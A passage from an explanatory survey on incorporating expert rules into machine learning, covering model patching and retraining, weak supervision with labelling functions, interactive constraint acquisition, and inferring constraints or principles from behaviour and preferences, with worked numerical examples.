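| Breast cancer, logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Breast cancer, LightGBM | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
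| Adult income, logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | +0.025 |
| Adult income, random forest | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |
| Adult income, LightGBM | +0.102 | −0.018 | +0.240 |

FROTE had the best result in five of the six rows, including all three for the mushroom data, where its gains were about 0.01. Alkan and colleagues write that it beat the overlay on every dataset, but the soft overlay gained three times as much with the random forest on the income data. The 0.240 in the last row is about six times FROTE's next-largest gain and may be a misprint.

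The hard overlay's losses are probably due more to the simulated users than to the method. These users edited rules by reversing a comparison, which makes the edited rule describe a largely different group from the original. Daly and colleagues recommend the overlay for small changes to existing rules, such as a new age limit, so these tests used edits it was not meant for. Their own experiments were biased in the overlay's favor, because the simulated user supplied unusually good rules.

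FROTE has also been tested with a mistaken expert rule. In these runs, the labels followed the old pattern and the training data contained no cases covered by the rule. When a user states less than full confidence in a rule, some of the artificial cases get a different label, usually that of the past case from which they were made. On the mushroom data, accuracy inside the coverage rose by 0.249 with a confidence of 0.8 and by 0.173 with full confidence. On the breast cancer data, the confidence level hardly mattered. Stating some doubt seems to be a low-risk way to guard against a wrong rule, though the best level is impossible to know in advance.

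### When more artificial data does harm

The first artificial cases usually help most. Once the model follows the rule almost everywhere the rule applies, adding more cases can improve little there, but it keeps moving the decision boundary for other applicants. This is clearest in logistic regression, which has a single weight for age. Adding thousands of approved artificial 28-year-olds changes that weight for people without a degree too. Tree-based models can treat the group covered by the rule separately, which may be why they needed so few artificial cases and lost almost no performance outside that group.

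On a dataset of wine ratings, agreement for logistic regression rose by 0.35 and the F1 score outside the coverage fell by 0.02. The overall effect depends on how many cases the rules cover. If they cover 10%, a loss outside the coverage counts nine times as much as an equal gain inside it, so the loss of 0.02 cancels about half of the gain. If they cover 2%, the same edit makes the model slightly worse overall.

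According to Alkan and colleagues, the losses start to outweigh the gains because the classes overlap too much and too many examples of one class fall in the other's region.

FROTE's check can miss the turning point. Nobody knows during training what share of future cases a rule will cover, so Alkan and colleagues weighted agreement with the rule and performance outside it equally when deciding whether to keep a batch. On that measure, the bank's old model scores 0.75 and the model that lowered the age limit for everybody scores 0.91, so FROTE would keep the change even though the bank would make fewer correct decisions overall. The check also uses the training data, including the artificial cases already added, instead of held-out data. A bank that can estimate what share of applicants its rule will cover should use that estimate as the weight and hold out some cases to check when to stop.

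### Patching or retraining

The overlay's main advantages are that it takes effect at once and is easy to undo. Widening a rule under the soft version changes decisions only for people between the old and new limits, whereas retraining can change them for anyone. This difference matters if a regulator has approved the model.

Corrections written in ordinary language can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) trained a language classifier to apply such corrections, called patches, such as a statement that a two-star review is negative. Between one and seven patches raised accuracy by about one to four percentage points on parts of a review dataset. Further training could require as many as 100 labelled examples to match a small set of patches.

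Alkan and colleagues point out that even one expert could write so many patches that the model and its patches together become too complex to maintain. The transformations can also slow down each prediction. They recommend using patches in the short term and then building the feedback into the model. *AIMEE*, an editing tool for this purpose, uses relabelling and artificial cases, as FROTE does. Daly and colleagues also expect their patches to be temporary. They suggest that once training reflects a policy change, the rule could become a constraint in training, as in the Seldonian algorithms.

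Retraining carelessly can be worse than not retraining, as evidence from real policy changes shows. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, adapted a model that screens advertisements at the Chinese technology company Tencent. New policies had banned, for example, tutoring advertisements that exploit parents' anxiety. The company had a huge archive labelled under the old policies and a few examples labelled under the new ones. The table shows recall, the share of violations that the model catches:

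| Training data | Old policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| Archive only | 0.858 | 0.443 |
| New examples only | 0.432 | 0.748 |
| New examples and 40% of the archive | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| ARGUS | 0.841 | 0.836 |

Training on the new examples alone halved recall on the old policies. Mixing in part of the archive prevented most of this loss, but its outdated labels still made the new policies harder to learn. ARGUS replaces those labels. For each archived advertisement, the model being trained writes an argument that it violates policy, a second model writes a defence, and a third retrieves the relevant clauses and examples and then decides. Training then rewards agreement with this decision.

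In a live test on a small part of Tencent's traffic, the share of violations that slipped through was 0.92%, compared with 1.42% for the system already in use. Human experts checked these results, so the figures don't depend on the models' own judgments. Ji and colleagues do not report how uncertain the figures are. The approach still weakens an old argument for patching, that people would have to relabel the archive by hand. It also suits policies that can't be written as conditions on age or income. A debate between models is unnecessary for simple conditions, such as whether the bank's applicant is over 26.

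A system can also replace the model with a new one built from a user's edits. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people a decision tree that explained a neural network, along with rules from a new population. Some could only read the tree, while others could edit it, and the system turned the edited tree into a new network. Average accuracy on the new population was 49.5% for the unedited networks and 71.4% for the edited ones. On the old population, it fell from 78.9% to 59.8%. When the system also helped to improve the edits, accuracy was 75.7% on the new population and 69.9% on the old one. The drop doesn't matter if the old population has disappeared, but it does matter to a bank that changes one age limit and still serves mostly the same applicants.

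As a compromise for models that people can read, *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* (2024) penalises every departure from the previous tree, so retraining changes a part only if accuracy improves enough. In a small example using iris flower measurements, the update kept two of the tree's nodes and regrew a third with a different variable. A reviewer then has to check only the regrown part and whatever lies below it.

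After retraining, a bank also needs to know that the old policy is gone, and testing the model's outputs may not be enough to show this. In *Change-Provenant Supervision*, Salas (2026) compared versions of a language model trained before and after a policy change. Their training answers contradicted each other in 32 cases, but the two versions gave identical answers to all 80 test questions when the prompts did not mention which policy applied. This single result can't show how often this happens.

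Salas therefore recommends checking the training data. In a simulation with six policy amendments, records of which answers depended on which clause were enough to find all 40 outdated answers. With one link per amendment missing, they were enough to find only 34. Checking every retained answer against the current policy found the other six. The bank can do this check easily, because a program can apply the new age rule to every past applicant in the training set and list the 27- to 30-year-olds still marked "rejected". Adding new approvals without correcting those labels would leave the old limit in the data.

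## Rules that label training data

Relabelling old decisions and adding artificial ones works well when the rule is right. But experts also know many rules of thumb that are right only most of the time, such as "if a message to the bank mentions a refund, then it is a complaint". Weak supervision applies such rules to large collections of unlabelled examples. Experts write several short rules, a statistical model combines their outputs into one label for each example, and a classifier learns from those labels. The finished classifier can contradict any of the rules, so weak supervision enforces rules less strictly than any other way of using them in training.

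*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a labelling function as a rule that either gives an input a label or abstains. A label model then combines the rules' outputs for each example into a probability for each label. Rules usually abstain only when an input is outside their coverage, but letting them also abstain when the label is uncertain helps. On a dataset of YouTube comments, the final classifier's F1 score was 0.87 with this kind of abstention and 0.78 without it.

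### Combining three rules

Suppose a bank has three rules for recognising complaints, and half of all messages are complaints. To keep the sums short, each rule answers for every message. Rule A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%, and their mistakes are independent. For one message, A's answer is "complaint" while B and C both give "not a complaint". A majority vote would go against A, but the accuracies point the other way:

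- if the message is a complaint, these three answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108
- if it is not, they have a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042

The probability of a complaint is therefore 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042) = 72%.

The bank doesn't know these accuracies, but it can estimate them from how often the rules agree. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of messages. A and C agree on 58%, and B and C on 54%. Now define a rule's edge as 2 × accuracy − 1, which is zero for a coin toss. For two rules with independent mistakes, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their edges. This gives 0.32 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C, so

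(edge of A)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64

A's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%, which the bank calculated without labelling any messages. The calculation assumes that the rules are better than chance, since an edge of −0.8 would fit equally well.

The assumption that rules make mistakes independently matters more. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) notes that some label models rely on it and others allow for dependence between rules. Suppose B and C are near copies that are both right 70% of the time and always agree. The same formula then estimates their accuracy at 100% and lowers its estimate of A's accuracy to 66%.

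This may be why sophisticated label models don't reliably beat a majority vote. Lam and colleagues compared five ways of combining the same rules. On comments about finance, the label models Dawid-Skene and Snorkel led to F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.60, compared with 0.56 for a majority vote. On film reviews, all five methods were within 0.01 of each other. On a dataset with 18 kinds of user request, a majority vote led to a score of 0.62, while FlyingSquid, which assumes independence, led to only 0.49.

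### What the classifier is free to ignore

A labelling rule affects only the labels, whereas a soft constraint adds a term to the classifier's loss. The classifier can learn from the other words in a message that "thanks for the quick refund" is not a complaint, and it can classify messages that no rule covers. But it may not follow a rule, even one that is always right.

That makes the method a poor fit for the bank's new age limit. If the other labelling rules reflect the old policy, the new rule will often conflict with them. A label model that estimates each rule's accuracy from its agreement with the others will then assign the new rule a low accuracy and the least weight, even though it is the only one that is up to date.

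### Learning where a rule applies

Assigning each rule a single accuracy is also crude, because rules tend to fail in particular kinds of cases. The phrase "highly recommend" usually signals a positive review, but not in "I would highly recommend this phone if it weren't for their poor service". In *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) therefore train a second network to estimate where each rule applies.

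People often write a rule after looking at an example, so in this method they attach that example, called the exemplar, to the rule. One annotator labelled the question "How do you throw a housewarming party?" as asking for a description. The resulting rule gives the same label to any question that starts with "how" or "what" followed by "do", "does", "to" or "can".

The second network learns from three kinds of evidence. A rule certainly applies to its exemplar. It does not apply to a labelled example that it gets wrong. If it gets some other labelled example right, it probably applies there. For unlabelled examples, the two networks are linked by this loss:

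−log(1 − r · (1 − p))

Here r is the probability that the rule applies, and p is the classifier's probability for the rule's label. With r = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the loss is about 1.27. Training can reduce the loss to about 0.09 by raising p to 0.9, or to about 0.08 by lowering r to 0.1. The first change makes the classifier follow the rule, and the second makes an exception. Semantic loss allows only the first, because it treats the rule as correct.

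Writing 68 rules for the question dataset took 90 minutes. The rules covered 95% of 4,884 unlabelled questions, but only 64% of their labels were correct. A classifier trained on only the 68 labelled questions was 72.9% accurate. Adding labels from a majority vote of the rules lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while the method with the second network raised it by 11.7 points. On the test questions where that network predicted that the rules applied, 98% of the rules' labels were correct.

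The gains on the other four tasks were smaller, between 0.8 and 4.2 points, and the advantage on the question dataset shrank with more labelled questions. The exemplars contributed little, since accuracy on the questions fell only from 84.5% to 83.8% without the evidence that a rule applies to its exemplar. Awasthi and colleagues also tuned the methods on 500 more labelled questions, which someone with only the 68 training labels would not have.

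### INTERVAL: judging rules and labelling examples

Experts have limited time, and they can spend it writing rules or labelling examples. INTERVAL, a system by Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024), in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, splits that time between labelling examples and judging rules that a program has proposed. It starts with 20 labelled examples per class, a large unlabelled collection and no rules, and then repeats these steps:

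1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples and on the labels from the rules accepted so far.
2. Choose an unlabelled example from a group of similar texts for which the classifier's predictions are uncertain.
3. Ask the person to label it.
4. Search for rules that cover this example and give the same label. A candidate must cover at least 100 unlabelled examples and be right on at least 75% of the labelled ones it covers.
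5. Show the person the most accurate candidate, to accept or reject.

In practice the system retrains after every ten examples. It stops when the budget for questions runs out.

Each candidate rule has up to three conditions, which can test more than the words in the text. For example, one reviewer had been to a restaurant three times and wouldn't go back. The system asked a language model to fill in the blank in "Overall, the experience is ___" for that review, and the model's answers included "terrible". A rule that labels a review negative whenever "terrible" is among the answers can cover reviews that share no words. For a news story about India's prime minister, labelled as world news, the rule "if the text contains 'prime minister', then world news" was acceptable, but the same rule with "international" was not, because that word is also common in business news.

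The table shows F1 scores, in percent, on six public datasets. Active learning and INTERVAL each had a budget of 100 questions. Active learning used all of them for labels, and INTERVAL used half for labels and half for rules.

| Dataset | Initial labels only | Rules written by experts | Active learning | INTERVAL | All examples labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 79.8 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
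| SMS spam | 82.5 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
| Film reviews | 61.6 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 70.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 87.5 |
| Question types | 55.0 | 57.0 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| News topics | 58.8 | 75.9 | 71.4 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| Average | 68.0 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 82.8 | 88.0 |

INTERVAL averaged 76.2 with ten questions, about what active learning achieved with 100. Asking about labels and asking about rules both helped, since the average was 78.2 without the labels and 76.1 without the rules. Asking about up to five rules per example was slightly worse than asking about one, probably because the extra rules were less accurate or repeated each other.

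These results assume that judging a rule takes no more work than labelling an example, which is probably too optimistic. Karamanolakis and colleagues therefore fixed the total work at the equivalent of 100 labels and calculated how much work a rule judgement could take before INTERVAL lost its advantage over active learning. If a judgement takes as much work as four labels, for instance, the total allows 20 labels and 20 judgements. The break-even point was 2 labels' worth of work per judgement for question types, 4 for news topics and both spam datasets, 8 for film reviews and 9 for Yelp reviews. If labelling a Yelp review takes ten seconds, a person could spend a minute and a half judging each rule and INTERVAL would still match active learning.

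However, the "person" in these experiments was a program with access to the true labels. It accepted a rule if the rule was right for more than a set share of all the unlabelled examples it covered. A real expert would see only the rule and one example, and would have to guess that share. The break-even figures therefore apply to perfect judgements, and a hurried judgement is worth less.

Karamanolakis and colleagues also tested more than 1,000 combinations of rules, label models and classifiers on each dataset to see which rules are worth having. In all six datasets, the accuracy of the rules' combined labels mattered more for the final classifier than the share of examples they covered. This is probably because a classifier can generalise to unlabelled examples but tends to learn errors in the labels it is given. The researchers suggest that once the rules cover more than half of the examples,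 experts should focus on making them more accurate. They also found that a rule set with a higher F1 score does not always produce a better classifier.

### Repairing rules with a few labels

INTERVAL only lets people accept or reject a rule, but adding an exception can often save a poor one. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleCleaner, which finds exceptions using a small set of labelled examples. The refining support vector machines also revised rules, but they shifted a rule's thresholds during training, whereas RuleCleaner adds conditions before the classifier is trained.

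The first step uses an integer program to decide which of the rules' answers on the labelled examples should change. It changes as few answers as possible while ensuring that enough rules label each example, enough of those labels are correct, and each rule is accurate enough. An answer can change from one label to the other, or between a label and no label.

The second step finds conditions that produce the new answers. One rule for product reviews treated any mention of stars as praise. Among four labelled reviews that it covered, two gave five stars and two gave one. RuleCleaner scores each possible word by how mixed the labels remain after splitting the reviews on it. Before any split, the score is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Splitting on "works", which appears in one positive review, lowers it to 0.33. Splitting on "one" lowers it to zero and gives this repair:

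- before: if the review contains "star" or "stars", then positive
- after: if the review contains "star" or "stars", then negative if it also contains "one", and otherwise positive

The word "five" would separate these four reviews just as well, and with so few labels, the choice of word is partly luck. The choice matters because the repaired rule still labels a two-star review positive.

Li and colleagues tried up to 150 labelled examples. The combined labels became more accurate on eight of nine datasets, even with very small samples. Accuracy rose from 71% to 92% on a fake-news dataset with 40 labelled articles, and from 60% to 77% on Amazon reviews with 20 labelled reviews.

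The number of labels actually needed is somewhat higher. In the main tests, half of each sample consisted of examples that the original rules had labeled wrongly, and someone has to find those first. If the rules are 71% accurate, finding 20 mistakes means checking about 70 articles.

The gain also depends heavily on the label model, and the figures above are for Snorkel. In a test of four other ways of combining the rules, repair raised average accuracy from 53.8% to 69.3% for a label model called MeTaL, but only from 68.5% to 69.0% for a majority vote. A user who gets poor results from a label model might therefore try a majority vote before repairing the rules. These figures measure the accuracy of the combined labels, and a classifier trained on those labels may improve less.

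Repaired rules are also harder to read. On news articles, rules repaired with 40 labels averaged 28 conditions and outcomes. Li and colleagues recommend settings that require about 70% of the rules to assign a label to each labelled example, so repair also extends narrow rules to cases they used to skip. Such a rule becomes a small decision tree learned from the labels, and the expert's original idea may be only a minor part of it.

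### When language models write the rules

Language models can write labelling rules in seconds, but the rules are not always good. In the same study, a GPT-4 model wrote a rule that labels a text message as not spam if it contains any of ten words, including "call", "message" and "buy", which are common in spam. RuleCleaner improved such machine-written rule sets on eight of nine datasets.

GPT-4 Turbo was less successful at repairing rules itself. On the fake-news data it raised accuracy from 71% to 81%, about half of RuleCleaner's gain. It corrected 90% of the wrong labels in the sample but kept only 65% of the correct ones. It tended to add synonyms, such as "negotiations" to a rule about "talks", which makes the rule apply to more texts when it may need an exception.

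Lam and colleagues tested whether machine-written rules are worth having when some labels are already available. They labelled about 1.5% of each of 11 datasets, between 18 and 1,800 examples, and trained a small network on those labels alone. On seven of the 11, it had a higher F1 score than a network trained with rules from ALCHEMIST, an earlier system in which a language model writes the rules. On ten, it scored higher than one trained with rules from DataSculpt, another such system. On a dataset about chemicals and proteins, the F1 score was 0.36 with the labels alone and 0.18 with ALCHEMIST's rules.

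EXPONA, the system Lam and colleagues built, discards any rule that is much less accurate on the labelled examples than the best rule of its kind. It matched training on the labels alone on one dataset and beat it on the other ten, typically by about 0.02. Most of its rules are small classifiers trained on the same labels, which no expert could read or edit. But on the three datasets where Lam and colleagues tried the language model's keyword rules by themselves, those rules still beat training on the labels alone, by between 0.02 and 0.07. Filtering seems to be what makes machine-written rules useful.

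A language model can also label every example directly, without rules. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o did this more accurately than the repaired rules on six of seven datasets, at a cost of $254. On the seventh, which covered chemicals and proteins, GPT-4o was right 27% of the time and the rules were right 38% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, so the main reasons to use rules now are that they cost little and people can inspect them.

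People and language models can also write rules together. In the DALL system (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user groups phrases by meaning and combines the groups into rules without writing code. For example, a rule can label a text "against" if it contains a negation followed by an expression of support. The language model adds phrases to the groups and suggests new rules, based on examples where the current rules conflict or give no answer.

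These tests involved real people, unlike INTERVAL's. Groups of nine labelled 370 restaurant reviews and then worked on 10,000 short social media posts. On the reviews, DALL was about as accurate as labelling by hand and clearly better than writing rules as code in Snorkel. On the posts, its users reached 85% accuracy much sooner than the other groups. All participants had a background in computer science, so the results may not hold for loan officers or physicians.

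## Inferring rules that the user has not written down

The methods described so far need someone who can write a rule, or at least judge one that a program has proposed, and often nobody can. A hospital ward manager may see at a glance that a draft rota won't work, yet be unable to list the rules a good rota follows. A program can try to infer such rules from the manager's answers to questions, choices between alternatives, or past behaviour.

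### Learning constraints by asking questions

In constraint programming, people describe a problem, such as drawing up a nurses' rota, as a set of constraints, and a solver looks for a solution that satisfies all of them. In constraint acquisition, a program learns the constraints from examples. It starts with a list of candidate constraints, such as "same nurse" and "different nurses" for every pair of shifts. It then shows the user possible solutions, and the user accepts or rejects each one.

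A "yes" is more informative than a "no". If the user accepts a solution, the program can delete every candidate constraint that the solution breaks. If the user rejects it, at least one of the candidates it breaks is a real constraint, but the program can't tell which from that answer alone. *Learning constraints through partial queries* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four candidates, c1 to c4. The user accepts a solution that breaks c1, then rejects one that breaks c2 and c4 and another that breaks c3 and c4. Of the 16 possible sets of constraints, five still fit: c4 alone, c2 with c3, c2 with c4, c3 with c4, and all three together.

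Programs that ask only about complete solutions may need exponentially more questions as the problem grows. Bessiere and colleagues' algorithm, QuAcq2, also asks about incomplete solutions, such as a rota with two shifts filled in. A "yes" to one of these means only that the part filled in breaks no rules. After a "no", the program asks about smaller and smaller parts of the same solution until it has isolated one constraint that it breaks.

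Suppose a rota has three shifts. The manager would never let one nurse work Monday night and then Tuesday morning, or both shifts on Tuesday, but has never put this into words. With two candidates for each pair of shifts, there are six in total. QuAcq2 could proceed like this:

| Monday night | Tuesday morning | Tuesday night | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | Ann | no | at least one pair of shifts needs different nurses |
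| Ann | Ann | – | no | Monday night and Tuesday morning need different nurses |
| Ann | Ben | Ben | no | the Tuesday shifts need different nurses, or the nights need the same one |
| Ann | – | Ben | yes | the nights don't need the same nurse, so the Tuesday shifts need different ones |
| Ann | Ben | Ann | yes | the nights don't need different nurses either |

Five questions are enough to decide which of the six candidate rules hold, provided every answer is right. If the manager had accepted the first rota by mistake, the program would have deleted all three "different nurses" candidates. The manager would rightly have accepted a second rota with three different nurses, and the program would then have deleted the other three candidates and inferred that the ward has no rules.

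QuAcq2 needs on the order of m·log n + b questions for n variables, m real constraints and b candidate constraints. Finding the two variables of one broken constraint among 81 variables takes at most about 25 questions. Bessiere and colleagues also prove that, for constraints of the "different nurses" type with at least three nurses, any choice of yes-or-no questions requires at least (n/2)² questions in the worst case, or 2,500 for a rota with 100 shifts.

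Sudoku has 81 cells, and 810 of the 19,440 candidate constraints are real. QuAcq2 needed 6,948 questions on average to learn them. Answering these at five seconds each would take almost ten hours.

### Reducing the number of questions

In *Machine Learning-Guided Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2026), Tsouros, Berden and Guns trained a classifier during the session on the candidates already confirmed or deleted. In sudoku, the classifier can learn that the confirmed constraints connect cells in the same row, column or block. The program then favours questions that break many candidates the classifier rates as unlikely, since a "yes" deletes them all at once. This cut the number of questions by up to 75%, but a 75% cut from 6,948 would still leave more than 1,700.

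Longer answers save far more. LlmAcq, a system by Mechqrane and Bessiere (2026), in *Active Constraint Acquisition Using Large Language Models*, asks the user to add a reason to each "no", in ordinary language. A language model turns the reason into one or more constraints, which the user confirms or rejects. The system doesn't need a list of all possible constraints, only the types that may occur. The table shows the average number of questions, including confirmations, when a program played the user:

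| Puzzle | QuAcq2 | LlmAcq |
|---|---|---|
| Purdey (matching families to purchases) | 180 | 34 |
| Zebra (matching houses to their occupants) | 572 | 59 |
| Sudoku | 6,948 | 53 |
| Kakuro (a crossword with sums) | unfinished after an hour | 49 |

The simulated user named one complete constraint, such as a list of nine cells that must all differ. When it instead named only two clashing cells at a time, sudoku took about 1,700 questions, and some runs ended with a slightly wrong set of constraints. LlmAcq stops after the user accepts ten solutions in a row, which can be too early.

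To find out how people describe errors, Mechqrane and Bessiere gave 12 students ten faulty sudoku grids with the errors highlighted. All the students' answers were more general than naming two cells. With simulated users who reused the students' sentences, learning took between 47 and 75 questions on average. It took the most questions with sentences like "There are two 9s on the same column", which don't say which column. General statements worked best. When the researchers wrote sentences such as "In each row, all values must be distinct", two rejected grids were enough to learn all 27 constraints, though the user still had to confirm each one.

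However, all the students already knew the rules of sudoku and could have written them down, whereas the ward manager may only be able to say that a rota looks wrong. In that case, LlmAcq asks yes-or-no questions and records one forbidden combination at a time. For example, it might record that Ann can't work both Tuesday shifts, but that constraint doesn't apply to Ben.

Another approach is to replace the user with a neural network. Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples*, trained one to answer the questions because people can't reliably answer thousands of them. They point out that one wrong answer can derail an algorithm like QuAcq2. Their own algorithm tests the candidates more or less one by one, so a mistake usually adds or removes a single constraint. But the network needs labelled examples. One version learned from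 5,000 valid and 5,000 invalid solutions per problem. Another learned from examples built around each true constraint, so someone would have to know the constraints already. Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, use a less drastic method, in which each answer raises or lowers the program's confidence in a candidate.

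Skipping questions whose answers seem to follow from earlier ones can also spread mistakes. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, analysed this for programs that decide which records describe the same person or publication. If A matches B and someone wrongly says that B doesn't match C, the program infers that A doesn't match C either, so one mistake causes two errors. When all the records match, each mistake causes fewer than two errors on average if one record is first compared with all the others, but if the questions are asked in random order, that average grows with the cube root of the number of records.

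Someone who only needs one good schedule may not have to learn every constraint. *Optimizing Earth Observation Satellite Schedules under Unknown Operational Constraints* (2026) describes a program that searches for good schedules while still learning the constraints. It typically found its best schedule after 5 to 21 main questions, plus some smaller ones, without having identified most of the hidden constraints. A learned constraint can also be wrong and still be useful. If two observations must be three time steps apart and the program requires four, its constraint may rule out the same competing schedules as the correct one would.

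### Learning from comparisons

Campigotto (2010), in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, observes that people find it very hard to state preferences before seeing any results, and often change them once they see what is possible. These changes are a problem for a program like QuAcq2, which permanently deletes candidates. Campigotto also notes that most people are more confident comparing two options than scoring them.

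GLISp is an optimisation algorithm that uses only such comparisons. Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021), in *C-GLISp*, describe how it works and extend it. Suppose an engineer is tuning the controller of a self-driving car. After each test drive, the engineer says whether it was better or worse than an earlier one. GLISp fits a function f to these answers so that

f(better setting) ≤ f(worse setting) − σ

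where σ is a fixed gap. Slack terms allow for contradictory answers. The algorithm then proposes a new setting that has a low predicted value or lies far from those already tried.

The engineer doesn't have to specify a limit for what is unacceptable or answer a separate question about it. A setting that makes the car unstable loses its comparisons with stable ones, so f rises there and usually at similar settings too.

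But the comparisons don't record why a setting lost. The required gap σ is the same whether the worse drive was slightly jerky or ended in a ditch. If the first few settings are all unstable, the algorithm still treats one of them as the best so far. The engineer ends up with a recommended setting but no description of which settings make the car unstable.

C-GLISp, the extended version, therefore asks two more questions after each trial: was the setting feasible, and was the result satisfactory? It estimates the probability that a new setting is feasible as a weighted average of the earlier answers, in which nearby trials count most. Halfway between one feasible and one infeasible trial, with no others, the estimate is 50%. The algorithm then adds a penalty to settings that are probably infeasible:

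penalty = weight · (1 − estimated probability of being feasible)

The weight falls when the earlier answers predict one another badly, so the algorithm relies less on the boundary while it is poorly known. Zhu and colleagues report near-optimal results after a few trials on three mathematical test problems and a simulated driving task. Because the penalty is a soft constraint, the algorithm can still propose an unstable setting. It also learns that a region is infeasible only after a trial there fails, so dangerous experiments should be run in a simulator.

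### Inferring constraints from behaviour

Sometimes there is nobody to ask about the rules, but there are records of what experts did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as inferring from demonstrations the implicit constraints that experts follow. An influential method, from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), assumes that the expert's goal is known and looks for the constraints that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

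Suppose a hospital courier can take a ward corridor (1 minute), the lobby (2 minutes) or the basement (3 minutes), and each minute costs one unit of reward. The method assigns each permitted route the probability

P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all permitted routes. A forbidden route has a probability of zero. On five recorded trips, the courier always took the lobby.

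| Forbidden routes | Probability of choosing the lobby once | Five times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.09% |
| Ward corridor | 73% | 21% |
| Ward corridor and basement | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the corridor makes the five trips about 240 times as likely, which is good evidence that the courier is not allowed to use it. The method adds constraints one at a time, choosing the one that raises the likelihood most. Forbidding the basement as well would make the trips about a further five times as likely, but the courier may have avoided the basement only because it is slow. The search therefore needs a stopping threshold, or it will forbid everything the courier happened not to do.

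Even with a good threshold, several sets of constraints can fit equally well. If the corridor route passes both a ward and a kitchen, forbidding the ward, the kitchen or both removes the same route and gives the same likelihood of 21%. More trips through the lobby wouldn't show which set is right, but a single trip that started in the kitchen might. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the method treats all constraint sets as equally plausible beforehand, so it can't use prior knowledge to choose between them either, although a person who knows the hospital could do so immediately.

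The assumed goal can also be wrong. Perhaps the corridor is permitted but so crowded that the courier dislikes it as much as a four-minute walk. The five trips would then have a probability of 13% with no constraint, compared with 21% under a ban. These probabilities are so close that it is hard to tell from the records whether the courier is following a rule or avoiding something unpleasant. The difference matters for another courier in a hurry, who could use the corridor if it is only crowded.

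The original method also needs perfect demonstrations. If the courier used the corridor once in an emergency, the program could no longer learn the ban. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that estimates the probability that a course of action is acceptable. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) accounts for chance and the expert's tolerance of risk. A pilot may keep a boat far from the rocks because the current is unpredictable, and a method that ignores this could wrongly infer that the whole safety margin is forbidden.

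A bank that studies its loan officers' decisions would face the same ambiguity. If all the applicants the officers turned down against the model's advice were seasonal workers from one valley, the unwritten rule could concern the work, the valley or both. The bank couldn't tell which from past decisions, but it could show the officers an application from a seasonal worker who lives elsewhere.

### Extracting written principles from preferences

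Many preferences concern qualities that are hard to express with variables, such as whether an answer is helpful. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) extracts sentences instead. It starts with pairs of texts and a record of which one people preferred, and looks for a short list of principles that explains the choices. Such a list is called a constitution, like the written principles that some developers use to train language models. The method has five steps:

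1. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices.
2. A second model groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group.
4. It tests how well these principles account for the recorded choices.
5. It keeps those that do best, up to a fixed number.

To evaluate the list, researchers give it to a language model, which uses it to choose between the texts in each pair. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the model and the people chose the same text. The baseline should be the model's agreement without the list rather than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because the model's choices aren't random even without the list. If agreement were 70% without the list and 75% with it, the list would explain very little. A fair test also uses held-out pairs, since a long enough list could fit the quirks of the pairs it came from.

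High agreement doesn't show that people had these principles in mind. If the longer texts in the data are usually more polite, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the more polite answer" will predict nearly the same choices. Grouping similar sentences won't reveal the overlap, because the two principles mean different things.

Pooling people's choices can hide disagreements between them. Suppose doctors and patients each compare 100 pairs of answers. The doctors prefer the shorter answer 80 times, and the patients prefer the longer one 80 times. "Prefer the shorter answer" then matches 100 of the 200 choices, no better than guessing, so the method would discard it. Extracting a separate list of principles for each group would reveal the difference. But two lists can also differ by chance or only in wording, so it is better to test each list on the other group's choices. In this example,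 the doctors' principle would match only 20% of the patients' choices.

Constraint acquisition has a similar gap. According to *Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (2026), the field rarely deals with several groups whose priorities differ. If two ward managers with different rules took turns answering QuAcq2's questions, the program could combine their answers into a set of constraints that neither would accept.

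### What a user can check

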